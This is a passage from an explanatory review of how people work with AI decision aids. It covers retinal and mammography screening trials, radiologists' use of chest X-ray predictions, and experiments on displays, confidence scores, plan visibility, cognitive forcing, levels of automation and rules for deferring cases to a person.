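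The researchers changed the rules during the study. Beede, the Google researcher who led the fieldwork, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral. The software could still reject an image, but a rejection now took a few minutes of a specialist's time instead of making the patient miss a day's work.

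The tool was useful when it worked. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients alone, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the software. Several nurses also hoped its results would help them convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' own readings.

Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, and says the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings. Google Research reports that these partners' patients can receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. Neither figure measures how many images the software still rejects or how many referred patients reach a specialist.

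Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a different arrangement that English researchers have tested. They evaluated software on 20,258 consecutive screening visits and concluded that it could replace the first human grader at a reasonable cost. People would still check every case the software flagged and a random 10% of the cases it cleared.

### Why radiologists gained so little from a good prediction

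A radiologist who receives an AI prediction has a harder job than the Thai nurses, because the radiologist has already formed an opinion from the same image and must combine the two. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well radiologists do this. The study first circulated in 2023, and the AI it used is older than that.

In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read cases with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of its output and had to answer questions about it correctly.

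Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues based the correct answers on the judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, who read every case with its history. These experts could still be wrong, but the results were similar with several other standards.

By this measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help them.

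Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. Radiologists who were uncertain also benefited, but those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a condition out did worse with the predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist updates an opinion. The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and the model works with their logarithm:

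log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with their own perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own view (d), counting only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

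Some predictions did harm because radiologists treated them as independent evidence, although they were based on the same X-ray the radiologists had read. Underweighting the AI's predictions wastes much of their value, but it can't explain this harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment in the right direction but by too little still ends up no worse than before.

In an invented example, 10% of all patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, while the AI gives 30%. With a shadow like this one, the AI usually gives about 60% to patients who have the condition and 30% to those who don't. Its 30% is therefore reassuring, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist with the estimated weights would instead compare the AI's 30% with the usual 10%, treat it as a warning, and raise their own figure to about 30%.

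When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a radiologist who treats the AI's reading as independent of their own will adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

They then worked out who should decide each case, given these mistakes. For one common finding, the best policy was usually to give the case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see the AI's prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, a radiologist would take part in only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. They calculated this from the experiment's data and didn't test the policy in a hospital.

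Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data with a wider set of 15 findings. The gain was again small. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error in every twenty. Both figures are high presumably because most of the 15 findings are absent from most X-rays.

Martin reanalysed existing data and found that a result from an earlier experiment, in which members of the public judged people's ages from photographs, also applied to experts. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, and among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched how often they were right also gained more. The second result is less secure because it was no longer statistically significant under some other reasonable ways of measuring or weighting the data. Because Martin had no new participants, the reanalysis can't confirm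 that another group of radiologists would behave the same way.

### Radiologists who followed a wrong answer

Other experiments have found radiologists trusting AI too much. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a test with 60 mammograms. When the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it.

In an experiment covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's advice so that it was wrong but plausible. The wrong advice misled radiologists in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before deciding, and still led them to abandon a correct answer in 61 of 180 when they first read the image alone.

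These results are compatible with automation neglect. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight on average can still follow it when it is wrong, if they can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. As in many experiments, the AI made errors far more often than it would in a clinic. In Hall's example it was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so the result shows little about whether its help is worthwhile overall.

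### One radiologist or two in Sweden

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could help use radiologists' time better. According to Lund University, the AI scored each mammogram for risk to determine how many radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

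According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist in MASAI read the mammograms that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, the maximum. The second radiologist therefore read only the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In the paper's own data, the software version used in MASAI gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds.

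Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading, which made the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate of false positives, where a woman without cancer is called back for further tests, was 1.5% in both groups.

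Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines trial figures from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates, and the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

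| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. If that means 44% fewer readings, then about 12% of the mammograms were read by two radiologists and the rest by one.

The trial shows that AI with fewer readings did at least roughly as well as double reading on interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them. The 12% drop is about 82 women with AI against 93 with double reading, which is not a statistically significant difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further, stating that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in later years.

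The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. The trial's figures follow from

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI. Finding more cancers at screening raises this number whether or not it prevents any later ones. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

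Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next round. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused trouble in that time. Either the next screening would have caught them, or they might never have caused trouble at all. The European position paper favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such a cancer two years earlier can make treatment easier. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if radiologists had simply found them earlier.

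### German radiologists who chose when to use the AI

PRAIM, a larger study, followed the introduction of AI at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Every mammogram still went to two radiologists, but either could use a viewer with two AI features:

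- A "normal" tag on the mammograms that the AI judged very unlikely to show cancer, which were 56.7% of the total.
- A safety net for the 1.5% it judged most suspicious. The radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If they called it normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider.

For all other mammograms the software showed no prediction.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called women back at about the same rate in both groups. But they chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, so women were not assigned to the groups at random, and the "normal" tag was already visible in the list when the radiologists chose.

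Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the difficult ones. They switched because, for much of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and its annotations didn't display properly for colleagues who used another program. As a result, the AI group contained too many easy cases.

The researchers had to change their plan of analysis. For each mammogram, they estimated how likely its two readers were to use the AI, given whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to those that could have gone either way. This changed the results a good deal:

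| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the raw figures, radiologists called back noticeably more women when they used AI, but the difference disappears after adjustment. The adjustment is sensible, and the result held up when the researchers varied their methods. However, the adjustment corrects only for the influences they identified, so bias remains if radiologists switched viewers because of something else about a case. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

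More direct evidence comes from the records of the safety net, which alerted radiologists to 2,233 mammograms they had just called normal. They changed their minds on 1,077 of them, called back 541 women and found 204 cancers. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so 0.8 is an upper limit on what the alerts added.

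The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among women with this tag, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the other group. Automation bias could explain the gap, although radiologists called back slightly more of these women in the AI group. With only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, the gap could also be due to chance or the choice of viewer. If the difference is real, it amounts to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

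PRAIM also leaves more doubt than MASAI about whether the extra cancers detected were harmless. The one extra cancer per 1,000 women included 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have interval-cancer figures, which take two to three years to collect.

### Why breast screening went better

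When the software in Thailand was unsure, the patient had to travel. In MASAI, a high risk score brought in a second radiologist, and in PRAIM, a mammogram without a clear prediction went through ordinary double reading, both without the woman noticing. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with Thailand, because the Thai researchers made a similar change to deal with needless referrals, sending doubtful images to a specialist first.

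The breast programmes also started with better images and more staff. They already had two specialists reading each mammogram, so the AI could save some of their time. The Thai clinics used AI because they had too few specialists, so fewer people could take over when it failed. Poor light and slow connections would have caused problems for almost any software there.

The chest X-ray experiment had none of these problems, so its disappointing result needs another explanation. One likely factor is that the radiologists received a probability for every case and had to combine it with their own opinion, which they did badly when the AI was unsure. PRAIM's software showed nothing in such cases. MASAI used its risk score partly to decide how many people would read each image before anyone looked at it, and this step doesn't depend on how well a radiologist weighs evidence.

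PRAIM's safety net showed the AI's view only after the radiologist's own reading, but this is a less convincing explanation, because wrong answers misled radiologists almost as often in that order in the experiment with altered advice. PRAIM's alerts may have worked because they were rare and usually concerned a specific area the radiologist could recheck. Even so, only about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, so the radiologists still had to reject many of them.

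Radiologists' training is unlikely to explain the gap between the experiment and the screening programmes. Those in the chest X-ray experiment received an introduction, examples and a test, and about 60% had used AI at work before. How the software was prepared may matter more. Vara set its thresholds using past mammograms representative of German screening and monitored the predictions during the study, whereas the earlier Thai test left out the ungradable images that later caused so much trouble.

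The studies also measured performance differently. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with and without AI, and scored both against expert opinion. MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme and counted confirmed cancers. It could succeed if the AI was good at choosing which mammograms needed a second look, even if no radiologist became better at combining evidence. It also didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show synergy.

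PRAIM gives a hint about that missing comparison. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged "normal". The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 15% fewer women called back and 56.7% less reading. It would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group despite the tag.

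## How information should be presented to the person

The chest X-ray experiment and the German screening programme differed in many ways, including what they showed radiologists. The display is the easiest of these for a designer to change.

Designers make four choices about a display. At the parcel depot, they choose whether the screen shows the clerk a recommended chute, the camera's confidence, the reasons for the recommendation or where the parcel will end up. They also choose whether the clerk checks one parcel at a time, a whole vanload or only the labels that are hard to read. The last two choices are whether the recommendation appears before or after the clerk has read the label, and whether the clerk can respond with a quick tap or must type in the postcode first.

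### What a recommendation does by itself

A bare recommendation already has a large effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They became more confident along the way, but the explanation didn't make them more accurate. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every answer. (The test statistics imply only about 27 participants.)

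A recommendation also discourages people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong and people could decline to answer. With access to the advice, they almost stopped declining, made more mistakes and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy helped only partly. This matters for any system that relies on a person to say when there isn't enough evidence.

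### Reasons that persuade and evidence that people can check

Explaining a machine's advice can make people agree with it more often without helping them catch its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. The other groups also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

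People with the fullest display followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the verdict. But they rejected just 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. Their accuracy was

accuracy = 0.75 × share of right advice followed + 0.25 × share of wrong advice rejected

which comes to 66.9% with the fullest display and 61.8% with the verdict alone. The fuller display looks better only because the model was usually right. If the model had been right 40% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have dropped from 53.4% to 52.2%. And someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%.

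The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. On those listings, people who saw the separate verdicts caught 25.0% of the model's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who didn't. Agreement didn't make the model more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that it was 75% accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts conflicted, people who saw them were no more careful than people who saw only the overall verdict.

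Written explanations did less harm, raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% with no clear change in how many errors they caught. Participants never learned whether they had judged a car correctly, and explanations may work better for people who get that feedback.

Evidence from the original source can help more than an explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third got an explanation from a language model.

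| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

(The last two rows follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, so a developer who measured only accuracy would probably have picked the explanations for their speed. But people who read the explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read the paragraphs, who in turn rejected more of the right answers. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, although its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

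The test put explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify whatever answer it received, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected anyway. A model that looked for mistakes might have helped. But a model that fails to detect an error in its own answer will presumably justify that answer just as fluently.

Explanations help people catch an AI's errors when they make its answers easier to check. The clearest demonstration is in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), where people had to find the right exit from a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of them also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

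The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and slow to solve by eye, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following them through the maze is slow. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people tried this version.

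Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by arguing that people check an answer if doing so takes little enough effort for what they stand to gain. Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The maze is limited as a model for other work because few real explanations expose an error as plainly as a line through a wall.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people first chose an answer and then saw the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, text explanations led 73.3% of people without AI experience to the wrong answer, compared with 36.9% of those with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, 59.0% of the time. Knowing the subject offers limited protection against wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found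 that tutors followed 66.0% of an AI's wrong suggestions about tutoring when they saw only its label, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

### Confidence and consequences

A confidence score can help people decide which recommendations to check. The score should be calibrated, meaning that recommendations scored 80% are right 80% of the time. But calibration is not enough. An AI that is right in 75% of cases and scores every recommendation 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which recommendations to check.

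Suppose instead that the scores are 95% for half the cases and 55% for the rest, and that a person working alone is right 70% of the time on both. If the person follows the AI on the first half and their own judgement on the second, they are right on (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 70% for the person alone. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

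In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI teammates, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. How much its confidence influenced them depended substantially on the quality of its explanation. The same paper cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which confidence scores did improve diagnoses.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's actual reliability but didn't improve their joint decisions. It also describes a 2022 study in which people did better when the AI's confidence was overstated. The reason is probably the same as in the used-car experiment, where anything that made people agree with a fairly accurate AI raised their score. Exaggerated confidence scores would be a poor choice when the approver's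 job is to catch rare errors.

There is less evidence for showing people an action's predicted consequences than for showing them the system's confidence or reasons, although the consequences are often what the person most needs to know. A list of the files that a command will delete is easier to judge than the command itself. Robot software can show a simulation of the whole job before the robot starts.

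### One action, a whole plan or only the exceptions

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, tested how much of a robot's plan people should see. Their software turns a typed request, such as "clean up the table", into a plan for a pair of robot arms. Thirty-five people each did one kitchen task three times, with a different version of the software each time:

- No plan. People could only reword their request.
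- High-level plan. They also saw the main steps, such as picking up a cup and placing it in a box.
- Detailed plan. They could open each step to see the smaller movements inside it, play these one at a time and edit the numbers, such as the position of a cup.

People felt more in control with the detailed plan than with no plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale) and found the robot easier to understand (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). The high-level plan did not differ significantly from the detailed plan or no plan on either measure, so showing people only the main steps may not be enough. One participant said that typing in where an object should go was much easier than describing the place in words.

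But people didn't complete significantly more of the task with the detailed plan or find the software easier to use. They revised their plans 6.9 times on average, compared with 3.8 with the high-level plan and 3.7 with no plan. They also reported a heavier workload than with the high-level plan (37.9 against 29.9), though this difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where there was little to fix with the extra controls. A sensible design would therefore hide the details until something goes wrong.

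Even then, people may not use the right level. Some participants who had trouble placing an object kept rewording their request when they could have changed one number. Because all three versions included a simulation of the robot at work, the study can't show how much the simulation helped.

People can also feel in control of a system without being in control of it. A 2018 survey by Israelsen and Ahmed, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describes an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's stated trust in it, but their use of the system didn't match what they said. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to influence what people do with a system instead of how much they say they trust it. By that standard, SHRIMP's detailed plan hasn't yet been shown to help.

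A display can also show information only when something looks wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts on used cars only when they conflict. That would remove the false reassurance of agreement, but they haven't tested it, and people in their experiment ignored conflicts. Showing only exceptions also means that a person never gets to question a mistake the system doesn't flag.

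### Before or after the person has formed a view

People who see a recommendation first may look for evidence that supports it, while those who judge the case first may cling to their own view. Experiments have found both problems. Radiologists who read an image before seeing deliberately wrong advice were misled almost as often as those who saw the advice first.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found a clearer benefit from late advice. In the study, sleep medicine specialists marked arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. They used an AI either from the start or as a check on their finished work. Using it as a check improved one measure of their counts, relative to the AI's own, by a factor of about four, and reduced their tendency to count too few arousals by about 24 percentage points.

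The specialists still preferred having the AI from the start, because it made them feel faster and more confident. The late check may have worked partly because it made them look at the recording twice.

Another option is never to show the person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, another person breaks the tie. For a yes-or-no question, if people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

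h × m + [h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × m] × h

With h = 0.7 and m = 0.8, this gives 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.7 = 0.83, slightly better than the AI alone. If people are only guessing (h = 0.5), it gives 0.65, which is worse than the AI alone.

The method did better than giving people the AI's advice, even when the advice came with explanations, in a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices. It did worse only where people's accuracy was close to chance. Its advantage came from cases in which the first person was wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, a tiebreaker often sided with the AI, while people who received the AI's advice too often kept their own answer. The method requires a second person for every disagreement, which in the example above means 38% of cases.

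### Making people think before they accept

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think a little before they can go on. The best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, found that they reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

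Later results on forcing designs are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the AI's influence. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), forcing can reduce how often people accept wrong advice without making them better at deciding which advice to accept. People who become more suspicious of all advice will also reject good advice.

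Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on plans, which are harder to review than a single answer. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving final feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. A fourth group did neither.

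People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who got the what-if questions. But no forcing design did significantly better than asking no questions, although the paper's abstract says the assumptions design "most effectively reduced overreliance". An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions design to less accurate feedback than asking no questions.

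People's ratings were again a poor guide to what worked. They rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, but it didn't produce significantly better results than either exercise alone. Average workload was about the same in all four groups, so forcing doesn't always feel like a burden.

Forcing reviewers to give an answer takes time, and how much time is worth spending depends on how common errors are. Suppose a forced answer takes 20 seconds and raises the share of faulty cases that a reviewer catches from 40% to 60%. If half the cases are faulty, the reviewer catches one more fault for every ten cases, which takes about three extra minutes. If 1 case in 200 is faulty, catching one more takes 1,000 cases and more than five and a half extra hours. A hospital might spend that long to catch one more cancer, but few programmers would spend that long to catch one more faulty command.

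*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. To limit the extra work, the procedure applies only to important judgements. The proposal leaves open whether recording an estimate first prevents blind agreement or just makes accountants defend a wrong estimate.

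### What a display must supply for situation awareness

*Designing Intent* (Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) applies a framework that supports situation awareness with three kinds of information about a robot: its current state and goal, the reasoning behind its actions, and its likely next moves. The supervisor of a search robot, for example, should be able to see that it has stopped, that it stopped because a passage is too narrow, and that it will turn back in a minute. Without the reason and the next move, the supervisor can't tell whether to help.

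A display need not always show all three, because people read one thing at a time. Suppose a supervisor checks six readings in turn and spends five seconds on each. A full round takes 30 seconds, so what the supervisor knows about any one reading is 15 seconds old on average. With twelve readings, it is 30 seconds old on average, even for the reading that matters most.

Chiossi and colleagues therefore suggest showing mainly the current state during fast work and adding predictions when people have attention to spare. They haven't tested this in an experiment.

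A display can also fail because people misread it. Christie and Losey (2024), in *LIMIT*, use the example of lights that guide someone to a lost phone. One person may take the left-hand lights to mean "go left", and another may take them to mean something else. Their software starts with arbitrary signals and learns from how each user reacts. It aims to maximise the information gain,

I = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ)

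Here a is the person's action, s is the situation and θ is the information the interface has, such as where the phone is. H measures how uncertain the action is. If the phone is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the gain is 1 bit when the person always walks to the correct side and 0.19 bits when they do so three times out of four. In tests with 37 people online and 11 in person, users did better with the learned signals than with the alternatives.

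The formula is also useful for testing other displays. If a user approves every permission prompt regardless of what it shows, the information gain is zero, even when the prompt is detailed.

### What this means for the cases

The maze results suggest that a coding agent's permission prompts should show what a command will change, in a form the user can check at a glance. This might help more than a paragraph from the agent on why the command is necessary. Users engage far more with plans than with single commands, but SHRIMP shows that engagement doesn't guarantee a better result. Editing plans at headquarters in the disaster game carried the same risk, because operators could change an order without seeing its likely consequences.

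People can quickly answer questions with a few fixed answers, like those used by the drone planner and the robotaxis, and the system doesn't need to recommend an answer. The options should include "I can't tell", which people will probably choose more often if the screen doesn't also suggest an answer.

Few of these findings have been tested outside the laboratory. The experiments on used cars, extracted facts, mazes, robot plans and forced questions all took place under controlled conditions, mostly with people who had nothing at stake beyond their pay. The sleep study came closer to ordinary work because its participants did a task from their own profession.

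The best evidence from real use supports showing advice selectively and after the person's own reading, as the German screening software did with its alerts, but nobody compared those alerts with a different display. The search-robot team redesigned its screen before the final of a real competition, but it changed the robots at the same time, so the effect of the new screen can't be separated from theirs.

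## What role the person should take

A clear display helps little if the person has the wrong role. The cases so far include six roles, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Answers questions, like the operator in the drone hunt | The system usually continues with less information |
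| Planner | Sets or edits the plan, like headquarters in the disaster game | The system follows its own plan |
| Approver | Accepts or refuses each action, like the user of a coding agent | The system waits |
| Supervisor | Watches and steps in, like the operator of search robots | The system continues |
| Handler of exceptions | Decides only the cases that the system passes on | Those cases wait |
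| Auditor | Checks a sample of finished work | The same mistakes happen again |

One person often has several of these roles. For example, the supervisor of a team of search robots also approved every find. An auditor sees a mistake too late to prevent it, but may prevent many later ones.

### Levels of automation

Engineers often place such roles on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles listed ten levels of automation, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned them into a method for deciding what to automate. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. The person therefore moves from being in the loop at level 5 to being on the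 loop at level 6. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, software might analyse mammograms almost entirely by itself, while radiologists decide which women to call back. To choose a level, designers first consider how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a mistake would do.

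Critics object that the scale treats control as a single quantity, so the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. The swarm exercises are a good counterexample, because software chose the drones and planned their routes, which let one commander direct more than a hundred vehicles. Without that automation, the commander would have had less control. Conversely, someone who approves a command they can't understand is at level 5 but has hardly any control over what the command does.

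Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that the loop metaphor reduces many differences to positions on a single scale. Arrangements also differ in whether the person or the machine goes first, how far their tasks overlap and what information each has. The levels are useful for describing who acts by default, but a designer who picks one level for every case may give the person the wrong cases.

### Which cases to pass to a person

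Deferral is a rule by which the system handles some cases itself and passes the others to a person. A sensible rule compares expected losses, where the expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. The system passes case x to the person if

L_person(x) + c < L_machine(x)

Here c is the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and any harm from the delay.

Suppose a parcel depot handles 1,000 parcels a day, 800 with clean labels and 200 with torn ones. The camera reads 98% of the clean labels correctly but only 50% of the torn ones. A clerk reads 94% of the clean labels and 85% of the torn ones correctly. The clerk makes mistakes on clean labels because reading hundreds of them is dull. A parcel sent to the wrong place costs $10, and having a clerk look at a parcel costs 50 cents.

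For a clean label, the camera's expected loss is 0.02 × $10 = $0.20. The clerk's is 0.06 × $10 = $0.60, plus $0.50 for asking, so the camera should decide. For a torn label, the camera's expected loss is $5.00 and the clerk's is $1.50, plus $0.50 for asking, so the clerk should decide.

The depot could also have the clerk review every reading the camera proposes. Suppose the clerk wrongly changes a few good readings, accepts some bad ones, and ends up right on 97% of the clean labels and 75% of the torn ones.

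| Arrangement | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Clerk's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 116 | $1,160 | $0 | $1,160 |
| Clerk alone | 78 | $780 | $500 | $1,280 |
| Clerk reviews every proposal | 74 | $740 | $500 | $1,240 |
| Clerk reads only the torn labels | 46 | $460 | $100 | $560 |

The figures for review are invented, but a better reviewer wouldn't easily change the result. Reviewing everything costs $400 more in clerk time than reading the torn labels. To make up for that, the clerk would have to avoid 40 of the 46 remaining mistakes, leaving only 6 in 1,000 parcels.

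In the last row, the clerk reads the torn labels without seeing the camera's guess. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a similar best policy for chest X-rays, which mostly gave each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's prediction. The Swedish screening trial also used a risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

The AI may be better than the person at deciding which of them should handle each case. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites experiments in which teams benefited more consistently when the AI chose which cases to hand to people than when people chose which to hand to the AI.

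### Why a good deferral rule goes out of date

To apply the rule, a designer has to estimate how often the machine and the person are wrong on each type of case, what a mistake costs and what asking costs. The machine must also recognise which type of case it has. Any of these can change once the system is in use:

- The machine's accuracy falls when conditions get worse, as when nurses in Thailand photographed eyes in bad light.
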